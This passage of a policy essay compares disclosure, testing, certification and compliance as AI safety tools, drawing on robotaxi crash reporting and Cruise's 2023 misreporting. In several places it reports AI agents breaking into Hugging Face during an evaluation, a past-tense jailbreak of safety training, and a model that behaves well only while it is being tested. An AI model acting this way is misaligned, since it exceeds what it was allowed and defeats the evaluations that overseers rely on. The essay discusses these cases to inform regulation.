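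The number of crash reports does not show which company is safest. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies need not report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. A company that monitors its cars closely also learns of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints, so better monitoring can make its record look worse. Requiring each robotaxi operator to report its monthly mileage would fix the first problem at little cost.

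### Open and redacted reports

NHTSA publishes most of each report but lets companies claim confidentiality for three items: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. It withholds the items a company claims until its chief counsel rules on the claim. Redactions in AI developers' safety reports create similar doubts, but in crash reports the other fields stay public, including the vehicle, the month of the crash, what the vehicle hit and how badly anyone was hurt.

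According to Electrek, Tesla was the only operator of automated driving systems to redact every written account of its crashes in full. In May 2026 it released all 17 accounts. Electrek judged that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes. If so, Tesla had mostly concealed information that would have helped its reputation, and outsiders who assumed the worst were wrong about many of the crashes.

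The accounts also revealed that at least two of the cars crashed while people were driving them remotely, as Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports. Better training or a faster video link might have prevented these crashes, but better vision software might not have. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) describes another crash, in which a car turned into a parking lot and hit a metal chain. Without the written accounts, readers would not know which problem to ask Tesla about.

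Waymo, Tesla's larger rival, publishes its mileage and its accounts of crashes. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Waymo had driven more than 127 million miles, with 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 91 percent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Outsiders can compare Waymo's crashes with the reports at NHTSA, recalculate the rates and dispute the comparison, for instance over whether the human drivers used similar streets. They still cannot conclude much about deaths, since 127 million miles is less than half of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

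Tesla has reported one crash per 6.36 million miles for cars using its Autopilot system. Those cars had a human driver who could take over, so the figure is weak evidence of how safe a driverless robotaxi would be.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise's conduct in 2023 shows that a company can give regulators evidence and still mislead them. Cruise (2024) published the fullest account, a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors.

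On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in a Nissan struck a woman at a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at roughly seven miles per hour.

The first news stories blamed Cruise for the whole accident, and its executives focused on showing that the Nissan had hit the woman first. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer told colleagues that the Cruise car had moved again. More than 100 employees knew the car had dragged the woman before that day's meetings with officials. Staff planned to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging and wait for questions. In notes from a preparatory meeting, a company lawyer called the movement the "biggest issue candidly".

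| Audience | What Cruise showed or said | What Cruise left out |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, video call on 3 October | It tried to play the full video, but a poor connection interrupted it | Nobody mentioned the dragging; Cruise sent the full video that afternoon |
| California's Department of Motor Vehicles, 3 October | Most Cruise staff recalled playing the full video; officials said it ended at the first stop | Nobody mentioned the dragging |
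| California Public Utilities Commission, phone call on 3 October | The car stopped immediately and contacted remote staff | The second movement |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, with a discussion of the dragging | Nothing important, by Cruise's account |
| Journalists | A clip that ended just before the Cruise car hit the woman | Both the impact and the dragging |
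| NHTSA, written reports of 3 and 10 October | The Nissan's collision and the Cruise car's first impact | The dragging |

A check of the presenter's computer did not establish which video the Department of Motor Vehicles saw. Cruise and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) also disagreed about whether Cruise had offered its video. The CPUC (2023) filed a sworn statement in which an official said Cruise had neither shown nor offered any footage during the call. Dilgassa (2023), a CPUC analyst, stated that the video arrived on 19 October in response to a data request.

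The written reports left out the dragging for more ordinary reasons. NHTSA's form asked for details from before, during and after the crash, but Cruise assigned the report to a paralegal who did not know about the dragging, and the lawyers who checked his draft did not add it. For the ten-day report, he asked colleagues for updates, misunderstood a reply about the woman's medical condition and wrote that there was nothing new. Cruise added the dragging only on 3 November, after GM pressed it to.

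By then NHTSA had opened an investigation, on 16 October, and California had suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars, on 24 October. The Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and, Newsday reports, recalled all 950 of its cars in November for a software update.

Cruise later paid the utilities commission $112,500, the maximum of $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). A consent order with NHTSA cost it another $1.5 million and recorded that it had amended four earlier crash reports to add missing details about the software's role. In November 2024 it accepted a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement that lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms.

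Quinn Emanuel found poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but no proof that staff had set out to deceive them. Yet in the criminal case, Cruise accepted responsibility for providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Quinn Emanuel worked for both Cruise and GM. Smith (2024), a law professor, noted that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not cover GM's.

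The three payments came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for GM. Losing its permit hurt Cruise far more, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business. California could impose that penalty quickly because Cruise needed the state's permission to operate. A regulator that relied on fines would have had much less influence.

NHTSA later relaxed the deadline, reasoning that companies usually contact it directly after serious crashes. Cruise did contact NHTSA directly, but still left out the most important fact. A five-day deadline would have given the paralegal more time to learn about the dragging, but Cruise had not corrected the report after eight days, so more time might not have helped unless someone who knew the facts had to sign it.

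### Reports that led to repairs

When reporting works, a company can fix a whole fleet quickly. In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo after reports that its cars had hit gates, chains and other objects a competent driver would avoid. Waymo found 16 minor collisions with such barriers, corrected the software and in May 2025 formally recalled 1,212 vehicles. The fleet already had the new version, so the recall mainly put the fault and its repair on the public record.

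Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The crash-reporting order did not reveal this fault because the cars had not hit anyone. The school district in Austin, Texas, helped to identify it by recording violations with cameras on its buses. The cameras recorded more violations after Waymo first changed the software, which showed that the first repair was inadequate.

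Self-driving cars can also obstruct ambulances without hitting them. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A reporting rule that covered such incidents would give regulators earlier warning than one limited to crashes.

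Software is harder to repair when the company that makes it does not control the car. Comma.ai sells a device that adds driver assistance to vehicles people already own. In September 2026, NHTSA began investigating the system after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). The device's software, openpilot, is open source, so owners can run modified versions that the company has never tested. Developers of downloadable AI models face the same difficulty because they cannot recall every copy.

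### What carries over to chat systems

Several features of the crash-reporting order would suit chat systems. A rule could require developers to report a serious allegation before deciding whether their model was to blame, and to update the report as they learn more. It could also specify which fields they may keep confidential. Regulators in different places could compare what they receive, which is how the gap in Cruise's account came to light.

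The order's 30-second rule would not work for chat assistants, because harm from a conversation may take weeks to appear. Suppose ten million people use Tarnwick's chat assistant each week, and one person in 10,000 needs hospital treatment for poisoning each week. About 1,000 users would need such treatment in a week when they had used the assistant, even if it never gave bad advice. Reporting all of them would make it hard to find the few cases in which it had recommended mixing dangerous cleaning products. Tarnwick should instead report cases in which the conversation concerned the substance involved, or in which the user, a relative or a doctor blamed the advice.

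Tarnwick's records show the advice but not whether the user followed it, and searching private conversations for possible victims would invade other users' privacy. Harm from a chatbot's advice also rarely leaves wreckage, witnesses or a police report. The case of Austin's school buses suggests that a better source would be an organisation that sees the harm without depending on the company. Poison control centres, for example, could ask callers whether they had followed a chatbot's advice and send the answers to a regulator without the callers' names.

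## How can priorities among the four be set?

A regulator that pays poison control centres to collect reports about chatbots has less to spend on checking developers' tests. Tarnwick faces a similar choice between spending its next million on more testers, an outside audit or a better way for customers to report accidents. Officials and researchers have defended several rules for setting priorities, and these often conflict.

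### The most severe risk first

The case for starting with the worst risk is that society can correct most small harms afterwards but not some very large ones. If Tarnwick's chat assistant gives a thousand people bad tax advice, the company can warn them and pay their fines, but if the assistant helps someone release a dangerous virus, a warning will come too late.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) applies this idea by sorting risks by urgency and potential consequences. Urgency depends on how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how little time remains to stop it. Consequences depend on how many people the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. Urgent harms with local effects need fast reporting and containment. Effects that build up slowly across a society, such as changes in employment, need long-term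 monitoring. Urgent risks with widespread, irreversible consequences need red-teaming before release and a way to shut the system down afterwards. Routine reviews can cover the remaining risks.

The evidence is weakest for the worst risks. The World Internet Conference relies mainly on tests of what models can do and on experts' judgement to assess catastrophic risks, while fraud and cyberattacks already do substantial harm. It cites an OECD monitor of media reports, which recorded about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026. Some of that growth may reflect more news coverage, but a regulator that spent its whole budget on preventing a catastrophe would do little for the people affected by these incidents.

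The World Internet Conference says officials should review the ranking regularly, because an ability that appears only in laboratory tests this year may be available to criminals next year. But it sets no numerical thresholds, so two officials could rank the same risk differently. Its definition of urgency also gives weight to harm that is already happening, which could make a disaster that has never happened look less urgent than it is.

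### Disclosure first

The case for starting with disclosure is that it gives legislators evidence for later laws. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) called this approach "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which laid the groundwork for SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom had requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and a means of shutting models down.

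Bommasani and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, where suppressing independent research left smokers less informed and weakened state efforts to protect them. They also reject the idea that evidence means only harm that has already occurred, since people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that regulators should first help people identify, study and debate the risks. But they warn that opponents of regulation have used calls for more evidence to delay it, for instance on tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985. Legislators who begin with disclosure could guard against this by stating in advance what findings would lead them to act.

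SB 53 had an early success of sorts in February 2026. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model that reached the company's own "high risk" threshold for cybersecurity without the safeguards its published framework required. The allegation may be wrong, but the Midas Project could make it only because OpenAI's framework was public. SB 53 also made any breach of that framework a matter for California's attorney general.

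SB 53 worked much less well in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, a state official told a hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The law covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, and this one began in an evaluation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes a July 2025 draft that also covered a loss of control causing financial or property damage, which might have included the attack.

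The public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to disclose it. OpenAI also let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, but limited their investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53.

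Critics had already argued that disclosure was too weak a starting point. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI preferred the RAISE bill as New York's legislature had passed it. That version required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. ARI argued that such duties give the public "recourse against companies that fail to protect" it. A company that only has to describe its safeguards can comply by accurately describing poor ones.

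Supporters of disclosure can reply that California is now learning from the evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. The company wanted to limit the definition of a serious incident to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That definition would probably exclude the earlier misuse of an internal service by OpenAI's agents, even though that misuse was the warning that might have prevented the attack.

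California went further in November, when the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set minimum standards for AI developers. Independent bodies would test models during training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI that designs its own successors. Gillian Hadfield, who helped propose regulatory markets, was one of the four outside experts who advised on the report.

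California moved from a disclosure law, SB 53, to proposals for much stronger duties in about fourteen months, as expected under "trust but verify". But the most important evidence came from an attack and companies' voluntary admissions, with little coming from SB 53. The proposals are not yet law. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have brought state policy forward by about two years. Singer and colleagues, who support "trust but verify", accept that California must ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Putting disclosure first makes most sense for harms that are small enough to learn from.

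### Testing first

The case for giving priority to adversarial testing is that disclosure, certification and compliance mostly report or check test results, so money spent on them is partly wasted until the tests are good. Testing before release can also find a fault while it is still cheap to fix and before it has hurt anyone.

However, tests before release miss a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that researchers got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. It also cites models that made more errors in real use than others with similar benchmark scores. A developer that spent its whole budget before release would have nothing left to find such problems afterwards.

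Even an accurate evaluation result can be useless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that evaluations have practical value only if their findings inform deployment decisions, and that other priorities may override those findings. For example, OpenAI's alert in late June did not stop the evaluation.

Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, offers a partial answer to the problem of missed faults, which is that good monitoring after release reduces the need to predict every risk beforehand. Customers would tell the provider about new problems, and the provider would add them to the instructions for every other customer. For example, an employer might notice that Tarnwick's program for ranking job applicants misreads foreign qualifications, and Tarnwick could then warn its other customers within days.

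Monitoring works for faults that customers can see and correct, but it would be a poor substitute for testing if the first sign of a fault were a serious injury. Testing therefore has the strongest case for priority where a single failure could do grave harm, provided that someone has the authority to stop the release.

### The scarcest resource first

A legal duty achieves little if too few people are available to carry it out. Suppose ten teams can each examine four frontier models a year, and a new law requires 60 examinations. The teams can do 40 properly, or all 60 in two-thirds of the time each one needs. Five more teams would be enough to do all 60 properly, whereas more laws would not improve the audits.

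In 2025, California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wanted SB 53 to require yearly outside audits, but only from 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law left audits out. In 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work under SB 813 and AB 1405, the laws on verification organisations and the register of auditors.

Waiting for more auditors can also prolong the shortage. Few people will train as auditors if no law requires audits, and the companies that might be audited can cite the shortage to justify further delay. An audit requirement with a fixed start date avoids this because audit firms can hire and train staff knowing they will have customers. The committee's 2030 proposal would have given them such a date, though a distant one.

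A regulator could also reserve the best auditors for certain work. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a California bill under which a state commission would write two sets of standards. Registered auditors would check whether a system met the legal minimum. Only the most qualified, designated as independent verification organisations, would judge whether it substantially exceeded that minimum. This would free the most skilled auditors from routine work, but they might spend most of their time on careful companies that wanted recognition. The public would gain more if they examined the most dangerous systems first.

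Standards take years to write, but an interim rule can sometimes stand in for them. Schnurr suggests that a high-risk system should be at least as accurate as the average person doing the same task, or as an ordinary technical system if that usually does better. A company that met this benchmark could receive a presumption of conformity. The rule would suit a system that reads medical scans, because doctors can often find out later who was ill. It would be harder to apply to Tarnwick's program for ranking job applicants, since employers never learn how the people they rejected would have performed.

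A developer can grant investigators access almost immediately, whereas training new auditors takes much longer. METR and Redwood Research had the skill to investigate OpenAI for longer than they did, but lacked permission. A law that gave qualified investigators access to records after a serious incident could therefore help within weeks. Many countries lack even a stable way to report incidents and share near misses. The World Internet Conference found fairly stable arrangements for this in fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it assessed.

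### Spending where information would change a decision

Scarce information is not always worth collecting. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment company micro1. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 interviews in 14 batches, roughly one every two weeks. During that time, engineers made only three updates that changed how the public version behaved, so many findings could not affect applicants until a later update.

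Zhang and Esposito conclude from a mathematical model of such a company that a finding has no value if the best repair would be the same whatever the finding showed. If the company cannot make repairs at all, evaluation only adds to its costs. If it can repair only one of two faults, knowing which is worse is valuable. If findings pile up waiting for engineers, the company should probably hire engineers before it hires more reviewers.

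Test timing also matters, because a result loses value as the product changes. In the same model, when sampling error is small, the best interval between tests is about √(2c/κq), where c is the cost of a round of testing, κ is how much the company loses from being uncertain about its product, and q is how fast the product's reliability drifts. A product that drifts four times as fast therefore needs testing twice as often. For Zara, after about five weeks a result was too old to detect even the largest effect of an update, though this estimate is imprecise.

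Zara's reliability improved by 0.53 standard deviations during the study. But the company had no comparable unevaluated agent, so the study cannot show that the evaluations caused the improvement. Two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the improvement itself. A manager who ignored the change of reviewers could have ordered repairs to the wrong part of the product.

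Economists and statisticians call the worth of such findings the value of information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines it as how much a signal could reduce a decision-maker's expected loss if used optimally. The value of a test to Tarnwick is the best average result Tarnwick can achieve with the test minus the best it can achieve without the test.

Suppose each of Tarnwick's products has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault, and releasing it earns 4 million. A test catches 80 percent of faults and never raises a false alarm. If the test finds a fault, Tarnwick can hold the product back and earn nothing. Alternatively, Tarnwick can set up incident reporting, a form of disclosure, which reveals a fault sooner after release and halves the loss it causes. The amounts below are in millions and leave out the cost of the tools.

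A fault in the home robot costs 50. Releasing the robot without either tool would lose 1 on average (4 − 0.1 × 50), so Tarnwick would do better to hold it back and earn 0. With testing alone, Tarnwick finds a fault 8 percent of the time and earns 4 in the other 92 percent of cases, which averages 3.68. It misses a fault 2 percent of the time, which costs 1 on average (0.02 × 50), so testing alone yields 2.68. With reporting alone, a fault costs 25, and release yields 1.5 (4 − 0.1 × 25). Testing should therefore come first, but reporting is still worth adding because the two together yield 3.18.

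A fault in the chat assistant causes a loss of only 5. Plain release yields 3.5, testing alone yields 3.58 and reporting alone yields 3.75, so reporting comes first. Reporting reduces the loss from a fault to 2.5, which is less than the 4 gained from release. Tarnwick would then release the assistant even if a test found a fault, so testing adds nothing.

With these numbers, testing alone beats reporting alone whenever a fault costs more than about 10.7. For the robot, testing is worth 1.18 more than reporting, so reporting should come first if physical trials cost over 1.18 more than a reporting system.

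The result for the chat assistant holds only if Tarnwick has no low-cost way to repair a fault. If it could fix a fault before release for 0.5, testing alone would yield 3.86 and would take priority over reporting. Testing keeps that priority as long as a repair costs less than about 1.9. Tarnwick should therefore test first for a fault that a new filter can remove, even when the possible harm is modest. The case for reporting first is stronger when a modest fault would require retraining the model.

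The same reasoning applies to a certificate, which is useful to a buyer who would refuse an uncertified robot. If she would buy the robot anyway, she learns something from the certificate but makes the same decision.

### What the sums leave out

Tarnwick's figures include only the losses it expects to bear. Suppose one in 100 of the chat assistant's faults could help a criminal cause a disaster that costs 5,000, and that a report would come too late to reduce this loss. The chance of disaster is only one in 1,000, but it raises the average cost of a fault from 5 to about 55. Release with reporting alone would now lose 1.25 on average, so society would do better if Tarnwick held the assistant back. Testing alone yields 2.58, so the risk of catastrophic misuse puts testing ahead of reporting, reversing their earlier order.

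| Product | Neither tool | Testing alone | Reporting alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home robot | 0 (hold back) | 2.68 | 1.50 | 3.18 |
| Chat assistant | 3.50 | 3.58 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Chat assistant that could help cause a disaster | 0 (hold back) | 2.58 | 0 (hold back) | 2.63 |

Tarnwick might never notice the reversal. If it could pay at most 20 for a disaster, reporting would still rank above testing in its own calculation, at 3.73 to 3.58, and strangers would bear almost all of the remaining loss. The company therefore has no financial reason to put the test first, which is the strongest reason for a legal duty to test.

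The sums also depend on treating the probabilities as known. For the robot and the ordinary chat assistant, the order of the tools is the same whether the probability of a fault is 0.1 or 0.01, although testing the robot is worth only 0.37 at the lower figure. For the disaster, testing comes first if the probability is above about one in 24,000, and reporting comes first if it is below. Nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented attack precisely enough to know which applies. Because a disaster would be much worse than a wasted test, Tarnwick should test.

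Attackers can lower the share of faults that a test catches. If they found new methods and the robot's test caught only half of the faults that mattered, testing alone would yield 1.3, and reporting would come first because it yields 1.5. The AI system itself may also lower the share of faults caught. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) analyses testing as a game in which an evaluator tests one copy of a possibly misaligned AI and then decides whether to deploy it. The AI has to behave the same way in the test and in real use unless it can distinguish them, in which case it may behave well only until deployment. If the test caught nothing for this reason, Tarnwick would release every robot and lose 1 on average, while believing it was making 2.68. Checks for evaluation awareness may then be a better use of money than more tests of the same kind.

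Finally, an average does not show how large a single loss can be. A guaranteed loss of 5 and a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000 have the same average, but Tarnwick could survive losing 5 and would go bankrupt if it lost 5,000. Money also cannot make up for many deaths. For losses of this size, a regulator may reasonably set a maximum acceptable probability and forbid release above it, however much the product would earn.

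### Which tool should lead

No single rule works for every system. Putting disclosure first failed to reveal the Hugging Face attack, and putting testing first can waste money on results that nobody will use. A regulator or company can start better by looking at the features that distinguish Tarnwick's chat assistant from its robot.

Whether the harm is reversible usually matters most, because the size of the loss determined the ranking in Tarnwick's calculations. If the harm is permanent, adversarial testing should come first, even when trials are slow. If a refund or correction can put things right, incident reports can come first and show the company which faults customers encounter.

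Certification suits products that are slow to repair, such as a robot's hardware, better than a chat assistant that changes every week. Testers need to examine each update to the chat assistant.

When physical trials are too slow to reveal rare faults, developers can release a few machines under close supervision and disclose near misses, but only after tests have ruled out the most obvious dangers.

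Disclosure works best when outsiders can see failures for themselves, as Austin's school district did with its bus cameras. If only the developer's servers record a failure, outsiders cannot tell whether the developer's reports are complete. The law should then require the developer to keep records and let inspectors examine them. Compliance comes first in such cases because disclosure, adversarial testing and certification depend on evidence that the developer could otherwise withhold.

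| Feature of the system | At one extreme | Tool that should lead | At the other extreme | Tool that should lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether anyone can undo the harm | Usually possible | Disclosure, through incident reports | Impossible | Adversarial testing before release |
| How fast the developer can change every copy | Within hours | Adversarial testing of each new version | Only through a recall | Certification of the hardware before sale |
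| What a trial requires | A little computing time | Adversarial testing, repeated often | A machine, a room and a person | Disclosure of near misses during a limited release |
| Who can see a failure | Outsiders as well as the developer | Disclosure, which outsiders can check | Only the developer | Compliance, through duties to keep records and allow inspections |
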